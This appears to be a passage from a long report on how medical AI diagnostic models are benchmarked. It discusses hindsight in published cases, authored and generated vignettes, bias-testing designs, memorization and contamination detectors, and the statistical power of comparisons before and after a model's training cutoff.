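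Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the 304 patients in Microsoft's test is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so the test cannot measure false alarms. A model that suspected lymphoma in every tired person would incur high costs, but its accuracy might not fall at all.

The mix of patients also affects the score, as it did for ChatGPT Health. Suppose a model is right about 90 percent of common presentations and 60 percent of rare ones. In MedR-Bench, 656 of the 1,453 cases, or 45 percent, involve a rare disease. On a mix like that, the model would score

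0.55 × 90 + 0.45 × 60 = 76.5 percent

In a clinic where 2 patients in 100 have a rare presentation, it would score

0.98 × 90 + 0.02 × 60 = 89.4 percent

The journal-like mix understates this model's accuracy in the clinic by 13 points. It can also reverse the ranking of two models. A second model that is correct on 80 percent of common presentations and 75 percent of rare ones would score about 78 percent on the journal-like mix, slightly ahead of the first model, but 79.9 percent in the clinic, almost ten points behind it.

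Real models may not have such a gap, since those that Qiu and colleagues tested diagnosed rare diseases about as well as common ones. If that were true of patients generally, the mix of rare and common diseases would hardly matter. But journals usually publish a case of a common disease only when something about the patient is odd, so the "common" cases in MedR-Bench are probably harder than ordinary ones. The comparison leaves out the straightforward patients who make up most of a clinic's work.

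### Writing with the answer known

Authors who know the outcome can select the facts that point to it. An experiment by Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, suggests how much such selection can improve diagnostic accuracy. Ling chose 181 cases that GPT-5.5 could diagnose from the complete text. When limited to three requests for information, the model diagnosed 33.1 percent correctly. It then read each complete case, without the diagnosis, and picked the three most useful facts. A fresh run of the model, given only those facts, diagnosed 73.5 percent correctly. Some of the original requests had produced nothing new, but when Ling matched the number of facts, accuracy with the facts picked in hindsight was still 63.0 percent.

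The experiment exaggerates what authors do, since a conference case runs to several pages and includes findings that don't help with the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of ordinary clinical writing. They gave four open-weight models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients and asked them to choose among 50 groups of diseases. The models were right 25.4 percent of the time with the triage record and the patient's earlier medical history, 39.7 percent with summaries that a language model had written in the style of an existing benchmark, and 45.3 percent with the histories from discharge summaries. Deleting the names of diseases from every version left the gap unchanged, so removing the diagnosis from a case, as CUPCase does, doesn't remove the advantage.

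The gap is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight in those texts, because the triage record also lacks the history a doctor would take at the bedside. The effect could be larger in journal articles, since their writers have more time to shape a story than a doctor writing a discharge summary, but the study did not include journal articles. Its results are less worrying for people who only want to choose between models, because six models that could order tests kept nearly the same ranking whichever description they started from.

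A doctor's decision to check for something can be a hint, as in hospital records, but the hint seems weak in conference cases. When Buckley and colleagues deleted the key normal findings, such as a note that the lymph nodes were not enlarged, the models' accuracy fell by only 2 or 3 percent.

Buckley and colleagues also used hard cases written by people who did not know the answer. They tested CaBot, a system that argues for a diagnosis as a conference expert would, on letters referring patients to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research program for people whose illness nobody has identified. CaBot named the specific disease or gene in eight of the 26 cases where the letter did not mention the diagnosis. These patients are probably harder to diagnose than those in the conferences, so the result doesn't show how much hindsight inflates conference scores. Still, the study shows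 that researchers can find rare, real cases written without hindsight, although such letters are not in a public archive.

### Unrepresentative on purpose

People who test on published cases concede most of these points. Buckley and colleagues call the conferences "highly curated", and *AI Consilium* (2026), which also uses them, acknowledges that they do not reproduce the disease prevalence, documentation or time pressure of routine care. Defenders of these cases can reply that a stress test is supposed to be unrepresentative.

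Published cases may even be representative of one use of clinical models, which is helping doctors with unusual patients. Lee and colleagues interviewed ten physicians and found that those in surgery, internal medicine and oncology often turn to case reports when a patient falls outside the guidelines. If doctors consult a model about the same patients, a test of that use should consist of unusual cases. Such a test can also show how to improve a model's answers. GPT-5.2 answered 56 percent of Lee's questions correctly from memory, but up to 82 percent when it could read retrieved articles.

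This defends the selection of rare cases well, but it doesn't address hindsight, which makes a case easier whether or not the disease is rare. Published cases are also hard mainly because a model has to know about unusual diseases and connect the findings. They seldom test whether it recognizes an ordinary emergency from a poor description, like the ketoacidosis patient's message about a bug.

Comparisons with doctors need care, since a general physician might send many of the conference patients to a specialist. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reported that Microsoft also tested MAI-DxO on a separate set of emergency department cases. It scored 80 percent, close to its 83 percent on the conferences. Doctors scored 47 percent on the emergency cases, much better than on the conferences, according to 박. The system therefore led by 33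 points on the emergency cases, compared with 61 points on the journal's cases, or 47 points when the doctors could look things up.

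## The case for testing on authored and generated cases

Hospitals and journals can supply only the cases they have. Someone who wants to know whether a model recognizes a rare emergency can write a case or have a program write one. Supporters of synthetic cases point out that a newly written case cannot have been in any model's training data. It describes no real patient, so anyone may share it. Its writer can design it to test for a particular danger, and can change one detail while keeping the rest the same.

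Mergen, Spitzl and colleagues (2025) used invented scan reports for several of these reasons in *LLM-powered TNM staging of neuroendocrine tumors from PET/CT reports*. Two nuclear medicine physicians wrote 108 reports about tumours of hormone-producing cells, and four models had to work out how far each cancer had spread. The team could choose the mix of tumours and didn't need patients' consent. They describe the design as a preparatory step before testing on genuine reports.

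Being able to choose what a test covers matters most for rare dangers. Finding ten patients who faced such a danger can mean going through hospital records for tens of thousands of visits, whereas a clinician can write ten cases.

However, a case is no longer new once it has been shared openly, and *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* describes plans to release its vignettes and their answers on publication. A generator can produce replacements, but someone has to check those too.

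### One chest-pain vignette in four versions

Researchers can turn a test into an experiment by changing chosen details of a case. Sheringham, Kuhn and Burt (2021) explain in *The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations* that, in a factorial design, researchers write a version of the vignette for every combination of the factors they want to study and keep the rest of the text the same.

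Suppose a vignette describes a 55-year-old who has had a tight chest for two hours. The tester varies the patient's sex and whether a relative has said it is probably just heartburn, which gives four versions. Because a model's answer can differ from one run to the next, the tester runs each version 200 times and counts how often the model advises going to an emergency department.

| | No remark | Relative reassures | Effect of the remark |
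|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 90% | 80% | −10 points |
| Woman | 86% | 60% | −26 points |
| Effect of being a woman | −4 points | −20 points | |

The two versions in each row differ only in the reassuring remark, which lowers the figure by 18 points on average. Within each column only the patient's sex changes, and the woman's figure is 12 points lower on average. Reassurance lowers the woman's figure by 16 points more than the man's, a difference called the interaction. A tester who started with the unreassured man and changed one thing at a time would have seen drops of 10 and 4 points, and might have guessed that a reassured woman would score 76 percent, when the fourth version actually scores 60.

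A difference in advice between versions is not always a mistake. A patient's sex affects the odds of heart disease, so some difference could be defensible, whereas a relative's guess about heartburn is very weak evidence about the heart. Also, 800 responses to one vignette are evidence about that vignette only. Sheringham and colleagues similarly warn that if one man and one woman play the patient in filmed cases, doctors may be reacting to those two people rather than to their sex.

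*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested Chinese language models on 19 teaching cases, some of them about chest pain. The researchers varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. Each two-way factor doubles the number of versions, so these five produced 32 versions of each case, and every version was run 25 times. The researchers chose complaints that have little or no connection with these characteristics, which makes any difference in the advice harder to defend.

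### Why a hospital database has no matched versions

Researchers who study doctors faced this problem long before language models. Epidemiologists had found that the use of heart procedures varied with patients' race and sex, but could not tell whether doctors' recommendations were responsible. To find out, Schulman, Berlin and colleagues (1999) filmed actors as patients with chest pain for *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*. According to the trade report *Does bias affect physician decision making?*, 720 primary care physicians each watched one of eight actors recite one of three scripts. The odds that they would refer a black patient or a woman for catheterization, an examination of the heart's arteries, were 60 percent of the odds for a white man. Because the doctors referred most patients, the gap in referral rates was smaller than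 the odds might suggest. If they had referred 90 percent of white men, for example, they would have referred 84 percent of the others.

A hospital database does not contain two versions of the same patient that differ only in sex. A tester could match men and women with chest pain by age and blood results, but the matched patients would still differ in other ways, including the wording of their notes, which can itself affect a model's answer. The notes also may not record what a relative said.

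A tester can also create matched versions by editing a real record. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment by Omar and colleagues that tested each of nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases in 32 versions, with the clinical facts held constant. The models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often when the text labelled the patient as LGBTQIA+. Supporters of real records can use this method if they accept that the edited patients never existed. Long records are harder to edit than vignettes because details that conflict with the change may remain, such as a later mention of a prostate after the patient's sex has been changed to female.

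### Twenty-eight psychiatric emergencies

The psychiatric triage study is a good example of a test aimed at a particular danger. Two psychiatrists listed nine kinds of psychiatric presentation and nine kinds of risk, and chose 28 of the 81 combinations, such as depression in someone whose children depend on them. For each combination, GPT-5.4 wrote four vignettes, one at each level of urgency from routine care to immediate assessment, and reviewed the drafts in a separate step. One of the psychiatrists then checked all 112 vignettes and rejected none. For every vignette, 15 chatbots read a message containing all the facts needed to judge the urgency, and said how soon the person should be seen.

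The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5 percent, each time advising an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.8 to 15.9 percent. Two chatbots, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, made 14 of the 23 errors, while seven made none.

The errors also came from only nine of the 28 emergency vignettes. Seven chatbots missed the same vignette, about a person with severe panic disorder who had eaten and drunk too little for five days, was disorganized from lack of sleep and could not stay safe without supervision. When explaining their advice, chatbots often described this kind of collapse accurately but gave more weight to the absence of a suicide plan, violence or another classic sign of an emergency.

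Of 786 wrong answers, 763 were over-triage, meaning they recommended more urgent care than the vignette's label, but some of the labels were doubtful. Fifty clinicians rated the vignettes independently, though only one had psychiatry recorded as a specialty and most had no clear specialty recorded. They clearly agreed on the urgency of 11 vignettes that GPT-5.4 had written to need an assessment within a week, and they rated five of those one level more urgent. On all the vignettes with clear agreement, using the clinicians' answers instead of the original labels cut over-triage from 36.1 to 23.1 percent. When at least three-quarters of the clinicians had called a vignette an emergency, 8.1 percent of the chatbots' responses still recommended less urgent care.

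The four vignettes in each group describe different people, because the researchers told GPT-5.4 to write independent cases rather than small edits of one another. Unlike the cases Ramaswamy and colleagues used to test ChatGPT Health, these are not matched versions, so the results show which patients the chatbots missed but not which fact would have changed their advice.

### Authored cases that anyone can read

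Authors can also provide a reference answer for each step of a diagnosis, whereas a hospital record may state only the conclusion. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2026) used 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each vignette presents a patient in stages, with questions about which diagnoses are possible, which tests to order, what the final diagnosis is and how to treat it. The reader selects all the answers that apply. The researchers ran 21 models three times on every vignette, and medical students marked the 16,254 responses.

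The models' overall accuracy was between 81 and 90 percent, yet they often had failure rates above 80 percent on the questions about possible diagnoses. Both can be true because the failure rate counts any answer that is not completely right. If a model judges each of ten options correctly 85 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will get at least one wrong on about 80 percent of questions. Accuracy was also lowest on the possible diagnoses, so the weakness seems real, but the failure rate makes it sound worse than it is. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, which probably lowered some scores.

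These vignettes were on a public website before the test, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been trained on them. A case written by an expert is therefore not necessarily new to the model. The poor results on possible diagnoses make it unlikely that the models were just repeating memorized answers, but exposure could still have helped with the final diagnoses, where they did best.

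### What the author decides in advance

Critics usually complain that vignettes are too typical. *Challenges in evaluating the accuracy of AI-containing digital triage systems* reviews studies that all used vignettes. It lists clear symptoms and diagnoses among their weaknesses, along with phrasing that may suit software better than patients' own words do. Testing only on textbook presentations can miss a serious fault. If ChatGPT Health's testers had used only classic emergencies such as stroke, they would have missed its failures on asthma.

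Like the writer of a case report, the author of a vignette chooses which facts to include. A vignette contains a potassium result because the author wanted it there, and a model can benefit from assuming so. Mergen and colleagues tried to reproduce some of the untidiness of real reports by adding ambiguous phrasing, but their physicians otherwise followed a template. GPT-4o scored 0.99 out of 1 at judging whether the cancer had reached the lymph nodes. Without real reports for comparison, we can't tell how much the template raised that score.

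The author's foresight also limits a stress test. The two psychiatrists left out 53 of their 81 combinations, and even the full list could not have included a danger that neither had thought of. Hospital records, despite their faults, may include a patient whom no author would have invented.

Rao and colleagues also question whether cases written by language models are realistic and whether they measure what they are supposed to. The mislabelled psychiatric vignettes partly support these doubts. But cases written by clinicians need scrutiny too, because few of the 21 vignette experiments that Sheringham and colleagues reviewed had evaluated whether their vignettes were credible.

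### An exam about an organ that does not exist

Inventing the medicine would keep test cases out of models' training data, but that is not the only problem with published cases. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) tried this approach in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, a paper for the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting. A physician made up an organ called the Glianorex, with its own hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the physician's notes into a textbook of about 35,000 words, and together they then wrote 488 four-option questions. The models taking the test had no access to the textbooks.

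The models averaged 63.8 percent without having seen the textbooks. Two physicians, who had not seen the textbooks either, tried 100 of the questions and scored 27 percent each, about what guessing would give.

One question shows how a model can do well without knowing anything about the Glianorex. A man who works night shifts has mood swings and tremors, exercises little, eats badly and drinks alcohol. The correct option includes taking a supplement, following an exercise plan, giving up alcohol, correcting his body clock and managing stress. The disease is fictional, but the answer addresses his listed habits almost one by one. A model can choose it partly through ordinary medical sense and partly by noticing that the author included those details for a reason.

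The researchers then removed the questions and showed the model DeepSeek-V3 only the four answer options. It scored 46.5 percent, compared with 70.1 percent when it also saw the questions. Chance is 25 percent, so it kept nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Its written reasoning included rules of thumb, such as preferring a highly specific answer when the others are generic. In one case, it chose option D as "the most 'constructed' correct answer".

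The experiment is strong evidence that new content does not guarantee a meaningful score. It is weaker evidence about vignettes written by clinicians, because language models wrote these questions and may leave traces that other language models pick up. Using two models as writers weakens that objection only a little, though GPT-4 Turbo did no better on its own English questions than on Claude's. The same approach worked less well on *PersianMedQA* (2025), a bilingual set of medical questions, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 35.6 percent from the options alone.

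### Open-ended answers and independent review

Griot and colleagues themselves recommend asking for open-ended answers, scoring them against a rubric, and having experts check the results. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 12 models 2,576 medical exam questions with and without the answer choices, and average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent when the choices were removed. If a model picks one of four options at random when it doesn't know the answer, lucky guesses explain only about 6 of the 31 points lost. Cues in the options can't explain all of the other 25, because options also help in legitimate ways, such as by showing how specific an answer the examiner wants.

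For triage, the argument for open-ended answers is less clear. The options are the same four levels of urgency for every patient, so they cannot reveal the answer to a particular case. When the psychiatric team dropped the four levels and asked for one sentence of advice, the chatbots recognized 96.2 percent of emergencies, compared with 94.4 percent when they chose from the levels. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) tested three small open-weight models and found that multiple choice helped some and hurt others.

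Independent review catches some faults better than others. The 50 clinicians found doubtful urgency labels that both GPT-5.4 and a psychiatrist had approved. But the two physicians who took the Glianorex exam also rated its questions, giving them average scores of 6.94 and 6.86 out of 7, where 7 meant the standard of the American licensing exam. Their review missed a flaw that was found by giving a model the answer options without the questions, when it still got almost half the answers right.

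An open-ended vignette has no answer options to test on their own, but its text can still contain cues. A tester can look for them by deleting the finding that should determine the diagnosis. If the model still gives the same diagnosis, it may be relying on a cue the author included by accident.

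## Whether models can recite medical cases from their training data

A published case and its diagnosis may be in a model's training data. Researchers test for this by giving the model the start of the case and asking it to continue. If it reproduces a long and distinctive passage, it has almost certainly memorized the text. Failure is much harder to interpret, because a model can retain the diagnosis without the wording.

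### How cases get into training data

A few collections of training text are public. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes eight terabytes of text gathered from 30 sources for training language models. The sources include the openly licensed part of PubMed Central, other open-access papers, open textbooks and openly licensed web pages. The team trained two models on the collection, so anyone who tests those models on open-access case reports should assume that the training data included many of the reports and their diagnoses.

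A model can also encounter a case through its abstract, which is usually free even when the article is not. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of Meditron, an open medical model, trained it on 16.1 million abstracts as well as 4.9 million full articles from PubMed Central. The abstract of a case report leaves out most of the patient's results but often names the disease. Sometimes the title alone names it, as with the report of urinary balantidiasis in CUPCase.

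Teaching sites also end up in training data. Li, Qian and colleagues read 400 passages that the smaller version of Meditron had reproduced from its collection of clinical guidelines, and 192 of them were the same disclaimer from WikiDoc, a medical education site.

The paywall around the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s conferences only partly keeps them out of training data. Kandpal and colleagues say that developers routinely train on copyrighted text from the web. They also warn that people repost copyrighted work under false open licences, so even a careful developer can train on it by mistake. *Jev in Medicine* (2026), an evaluation of a text-only model, points out that the final diagnoses of the journal's cases are available online and that another benchmark, DiagnosisArena, includes some of the journal's case reports.

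Testers sometimes make recall easier by accident. *AI Consilium* gave its models each article's title and DOI before they discussed the case. The paper acknowledges that its results cannot separate memory from reasoning.

### Asking for the next sentence

The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) gives the usual definition behind these tests. A training text is "discoverably memorized" if the model, given the opening of the text, produces the rest exactly.

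In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) applied a version of this test to VivaBench, their set of interactive cases built from published case reports. They gave six models the title and first sentence of each report and asked for the second sentence exactly as printed. In half the runs, they also named the journal, in case that helped. They scored each answer against the real sentence with BLEURT, which estimates similarity of meaning, and ROUGE-L, which measures how many words the two sentences share in the same order.

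A model can get a high overlap score without having memorized the case. Suppose a journal had published the case of the young woman with ketoacidosis, and the report's second sentence was "She reported nausea, thirst and frequent urination since the previous day." A model that had never seen the report might guess "She reported nausea, vomiting and abdominal pain since the previous day." Each sentence has 11 words, and eight of them match in order, so the ROUGE-L score is 8/11, or 0.73. Yet the model got two of her three symptoms wrong, and the longest unbroken match is the four words "since the previous day".

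A good test also scores the model's answer against a control, such as a passage from an unrelated report. Stock phrases will match the control too, so only overlap beyond the control's level counts as possible evidence of memorization. Long unbroken matches are better evidence than scattered words, especially if they contain details nobody could guess.

Chiu and colleagues did not use a control text, but the models' scores were so low that one was hardly needed. Average ROUGE-L was between 0.08 and 0.18, which for two 20-word sentences means about two to four words in common. The researchers read the answers that ranked in the top tenth by either measure and found no exact matches. The models also failed to name the journal when given the title, or the authors when given the title and journal, and they often made up references. Chiu and colleagues conclude that the models were unlikely to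 have memorized the reports directly.

### Testing models that are known to have read the text

Researchers can judge how much a failure to recite means only by trying the test on a model whose training data they know. Li, Qian and colleagues did this with several open medical models. Each was a general model that developers had trained further on medical text, so the researchers could compare it with the general model it came from. They gave each model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a training document and let it write up to 500 more. They counted a document as memorized if the output contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from that document.

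| Training text | Model that trained on it | Memorized | Llama 2 | Original LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III hospital notes | Me-LLaMA 13B | 15.32% | 0.10% | 0.24% |
| Clinical guidelines | Meditron 7B | 10.48% | 1.23% | 1.30% |
| PubMed Central articles | Meditron 7B | 0.25% | 0.18% | 0.11% |

Me-LLaMA's training data included notes from MIMIC, the Boston hospital database, and the model recited from about one note in seven. Its base model, Llama 2, recited from one in a thousand. The comparison is not quite even, because Me-LLaMA had 13 billion parameters and the Llama 2 version had 7 billion, and larger models memorize more. But going from 7 to 70 billion parameters only doubled Meditron's rate on guidelines, so size cannot explain a 150-fold difference.

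Some of the recited text may have been boilerplate that recurs across a hospital's notes, as the WikiDoc disclaimer recurs across guidelines. Even so, nobody should treat MIMIC patients as new to Me-LLaMA, a model that a hospital researcher might well choose to test on them.

For published cases, the last row of the table matters more. Meditron's developers trained it on millions of PubMed Central articles, but it recited 30 tokens from only 0.25 percent of them, barely more than Llama 2 did. Llama 2's training data is secret and may have included some of the same articles. The original LLaMA's training data is public and did not include them, but it recited 30 tokens from 0.11 percent. In a test of 1,000 articles, Meditron would recite from two or three and the original LLaMA from one, so the test can hardly distinguish a model that was trained on the articles from one that was not.

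This makes the VivaBench result much less reassuring. The six models could have been trained on every report and still produced no exact match. Chiu and colleagues also gave them only short openings, and longer openings draw out more. When Li, Qian and colleagues trained a model called Med-Llama-3 on 10,000 patient records from Yale, it recited from 4.6 percent of the records after an opening of 50 tokens and from 30.5 percent after 500. Memory of the records does not explain all of that increase, because the same model without the Yale training rose from 0 to 8.8 percent.

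Repetition probably explains much of the difference between guidelines and journal articles. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research, which consistently found that models recite a text more readily if it occurs many times in the training data. The disclaimer appears on many WikiDoc pages, whereas most case reports have few copies. A famous conference case that many sites have reproduced could be easier to recite than an ordinary report, so models may be able to recite some cases in a benchmark even if they recite little on average.

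### A weak signal on MIMIC reports

The training data of commercial models is secret, so tests of these models rely more on the control text. In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 154,834 emergency visits in MIMIC and checked whether models could already recite text from the database. They cut radiology reports halfway through the findings and asked three models to continue. They compared each continuation with the missing half and, as a control, with a report drawn at random from the same database.

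| Model | Average longest match with the missing text | With the random report | Exact ten-token matches | With the random report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-550B | 2.9 tokens | 1.6 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.2 tokens | 1.3 | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.2 tokens | 1.7 | 3.2% | 0% |

The two proprietary models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, matched some ten-token sequences exactly, while the open-weight Nemotron matched none. The longest match was twelve tokens, about the length of a routine remark about normal heart size and clear lungs, so it could easily come from a radiologist's template. Li, Guo and colleagues do not think it establishes memorization, particularly as they had few samples from the proprietary models. But they do not rule out exposure, because MIMIC text circulates widely and a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

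The random report is also a weak control. The second half of a chest X-ray report will resemble a model's continuation of the first half more than it resembles a report on an ankle. Some of the excess similarity may therefore reflect the subject of the scan. A stricter control would be a different patient's report on the same kind of scan with similar findings.

Li, Guo and colleagues give two reasons to think that any exposure had little effect on their results. The first is that Nemotron, which showed no signal, was not the weakest system they tested. This is not very persuasive, because in their main comparison Nemotron scored below both models that did show a signal, and the systems it beat included an 8-billion-parameter medical model. The second reason is better. A model that remembered these patients should be able to name diagnoses the record does not state. The general models found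 only 9 to 31 percent of those, while a clinician working from the same records found 48 percent.

### Remembering the diagnosis but not the wording

Language models can remember facts from a case without being able to recite its text, much as a medical student may remember for years that the man in a famous case had drunk hand sanitizer but be unable to quote a line of the article. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call this factual memorization and distinguish it from verbatim memorization, the only kind that a recitation test detects.

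To study learning facts separately from memorizing text verbatim, researchers had GPT-4o invent events and write about each one in several styles, such as a news article, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry. They mixed these documents into ordinary web text, trained small open models on the mixture, and then asked the models about the events, leaving out questions that GPT-4o could answer without the documents. The models often learned facts without being able to recite the documents that contained them, and the conditions that favoured one kind of memorization did not always favour the other. The models learned the facts better from varied documents than from bare lists.

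That last finding matters for case challenges because a well-known puzzle may appear in a model's training data as an article, a summary on a teaching site and an argument among doctors on a forum. Even if no single version appears often enough for the model to recite it, all of them connect the same odd findings with the same diagnosis. The evidence is indirect because the experiment used invented events rather than patients. The researchers also caution that their models may have learned the general character of the invented material as well as individual facts.

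Li, Qian and colleagues removed one of the four answer options from each of a set of medical exam questions and asked models to supply it. After training on the questions in MedMCQA, a set from Indian medical entrance exams, Med-Llama-3 supplied the exact missing option 18.1 percent of the time, although it recited 30 tokens from only 0.19 percent of the questions. Most of that 18.1 percent was not memory of the training set, since a model with some medical knowledge can often guess the fourth drug in a list. The general model Llama 3 supplied the missing option 14.2 percent of the time, and the original LLaMA, whose developers had not trained it on these questions, did so 6.0 percent of the time.

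Nananukul and Kejriwal tried a harder version on three sets of exam questions. They showed models only the answer options and asked them to rebuild the question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the result matched the original in substance, not wording. The strongest models rebuilt about a quarter of the questions but were still accurate on the rest, which suggests that their scores did not depend mainly on remembered questions. The test is inconclusive, because a model can infer a question from distinctive options or fail to rebuild one it has seen. A model that can recall a diagnosis from a patient's findings may also be unable to recall the patient from a list of diagnoses.

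A more direct test of whether a model has memorized answers would give it just enough detail to identify a published case, such as the title and the patient's age, and ask for the diagnosis. To account for lucky guesses, testers would compare its accuracy on these cases with its accuracy on cases it could not have read. Testers can make a similar comparison with full cases, using those published before and after the model's knowledge cutoff.

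### Two detectors that flagged the wrong model

When a model is open, researchers can also look for contamination by examining the probability it assigns to every token. Several detectors use these probabilities to judge whether a text is suspiciously easy for the model to predict. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) tested two such detectors and two others on models that answer questions about medical images.

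One detector, based on a score called Min-K%++, uses the fifth of an answer's tokens that were hardest for the model to predict. If even those were easy to predict, the model may have been trained on the answer. The detector compares the model's score on each question with the median of the other models' scores, and flags the model if the gap is very large on more than 5 percent of questions. Another detector lists the 25 questions whose answers were most suspiciously easy for each model to predict and checks whether the lists match, which could mean that the models were trained on the same data.

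Both detectors seemed to find contamination in SLAKE, a public set of questions about scans. The first flagged two of the four models, CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision, with very large gaps on about 24 percent of questions. The second produced identical lists of 25 questions for the two models. In an earlier draft, Xu and colleagues had taken this match as evidence of shared training data.

They then added BLIP-2, a general image model from 2023 whose developers had reported no training on medical image questions. In the enlarged comparison, BLIP-2 had very large gaps on 19.8 percent of questions, about the same as CheXagent (19.2 percent) and LLaVA-OneVision (19.6 percent). All three models had the same list of 25 questions.

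The detectors had found a set of easy questions, mostly ones answered with yes, no or the name of a single organ. The other two models in the original group had unusually low scores throughout SLAKE. They made up most of the comparison group for CheXagent and pulled the median down, so ordinary scores looked unusually high. CheXagent may still have trained on SLAKE, but these detectors can't show that it did.

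A third detector compares how well a model predicts the benchmark in its published order and in 10,000 random orders. A model that trained on the published file might predict the original order better. This detector flagged LLaVA-OneVision on PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, but it also flagged BLIP-2, probably because PathVQA groups its questions by source slide. On SLAKE it flagged only Qwen2.5-VL, and the signal disappeared when the researchers sorted the questions in an arbitrary order, as expected if the model had learned the published order. On OmniMedVQA, a larger set, it flagged all five models that the researchers suspected and did not flag BLIP-2.

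The remaining detector searched 1.85 million figures from PubMed Central for near-copies of the test images. It flagged 19.8 percent of SLAKE's images under one setting and 4.2 percent under a stricter one. The researchers looked at all 20 distinct flagged images and found that at least 19 of the matches showed a different patient scanned from the same angle.

BLIP-2 is an imperfect baseline because SLAKE and PathVQA were already online when it came out, and its developers may not have documented all of its training data. It is a safer baseline for OmniMedVQA, which is newer than the model. Testers who use written cases also need a baseline. Before they conclude that a model was trained on a case, they should run the same detector on a model that almost certainly was not.

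### When remembering a case is useful

Medicine requires a lot of memory, so a test should not penalize all memorization. Li, Qian and colleagues call memorization beneficial when a model recalls drug effects or guidelines, uninformative when it repeats disclaimers, and harmful when it reproduces test items or patients' private details. Of the passages they read from the smaller Meditron model, 118 were about drugs and 39 were about patient care.

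Useful and harmful memorization can increase together. As Med-Llama-3 trained on the Yale records, its accuracy on other patients rose until the seventh pass through the data, when it was already reciting from 7.5 percent of the records. After three more passes, it was reciting from 11.6 percent and its accuracy had fallen. Stopping training at peak accuracy therefore limited recitation but did not prevent it.

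Memory of a case distorts a model's test score when it helps the model more with that case than with another patient who has the same illness. Suppose that before reading a set of published cases, a model would get 60 percent right on both those cases and a comparable set of new patients. After reading them, it gets 85 percent right on the published cases and 70 percent on the new patients. Ten of the 25 points it gained on the published cases come from medical knowledge that also helps with new patients, and the other 15 come from memory of those particular cases. The 85 percent score would therefore overstate how well the model would do with a hospital's new patients.

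Medical knowledge is hard to separate from memorized answers in the rarest cases. When a report is the first to link a drug with a disease, that link is both medical knowledge and the answer to the test item. A model that learned the link from the report could help the next patient who takes the drug, but its correct answer on the original case does not show that it could have worked out the link, as the reporting doctors had to. There may be no second patient to test whether the knowledge transfers, and changing the first patient's age or job makes the case look different but keeps the link that the model memorized.

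## Whether scores fall on cases the models cannot have seen

A model that cannot reproduce a published case may still have memorized its diagnosis, so researchers also look for signs of memorization in the scores. If a model does well partly because the test cases were in its training data, it should do worse on comparable cases that were not. Researchers can check this by comparing its accuracy on cases published before and after its knowledge cutoff, or by testing it on held-out cases, preferably alongside public cases of the same kind.

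The before-and-after comparison is easy to run because every journal article carries a date. However, newer cases may differ from older ones in other ways. A held-out set can come from the same batch as the public cases, so the two are more alike, but someone has to keep it secret.

### Too few new conferences

Brodeur and colleagues split their 143 *New England Journal of Medicine* conferences into those from before and after o1-preview's training cutoff, October 2023. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 79.8 percent of the older cases and 73.5 percent of the newer ones. The researchers reported no evidence of a significant difference (P = 0.59). If the model were equally good at both groups, chance would produce a gap at least this wide 59 percent of the time.

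That is correct, but it does not show that the scores were the same. The only whole numbers that fit the two percentages and the overall score of 78.3 percent are 87 of 109 older cases and 25 of 34 newer ones. The gap is 6.3 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.798 × 0.202 / 109 + 0.735 × 0.265 / 34) = 0.085, or 8.5 points

The 95 percent confidence interval (1.96 standard errors to either side) runs from about −10 to +23 points, so the results are compatible with o1-preview doing anywhere from 10 points better to 23 points worse on the newer cases. An inflation of 16 points, well inside that range, would equal the model's whole lead over GPT-4 on 70 of the conferences (88.6 percent against 72.9). Those 70 cases all date from 2021 and 2022, before o1-preview's cutoff, though GPT-4 may have read some of them too.

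Most of the uncertainty comes from the 34 newer cases. Even with unlimited older cases, the margin of error would be about 15 points either way. A test of this size would detect a true 10-point drop no more than about a quarter of the time, and the drop would have to be about 25 points for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The same chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 75 percent would require about 1,100 cases in each group. The journal printed the 34 newer cases in about 11 months, so at that rate it would take about 30 years to print 1,100 new ones.

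### Fifty-six recent cases and six secret ones

A second comparison comes from Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, in which models must request findings from the same journal's cases. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent of their 304 cases and ran no system on them until they had settled their methods. They wanted to check for memorization and overfitting, which can happen when developers keep adjusting a system until it works on a particular set of cases.

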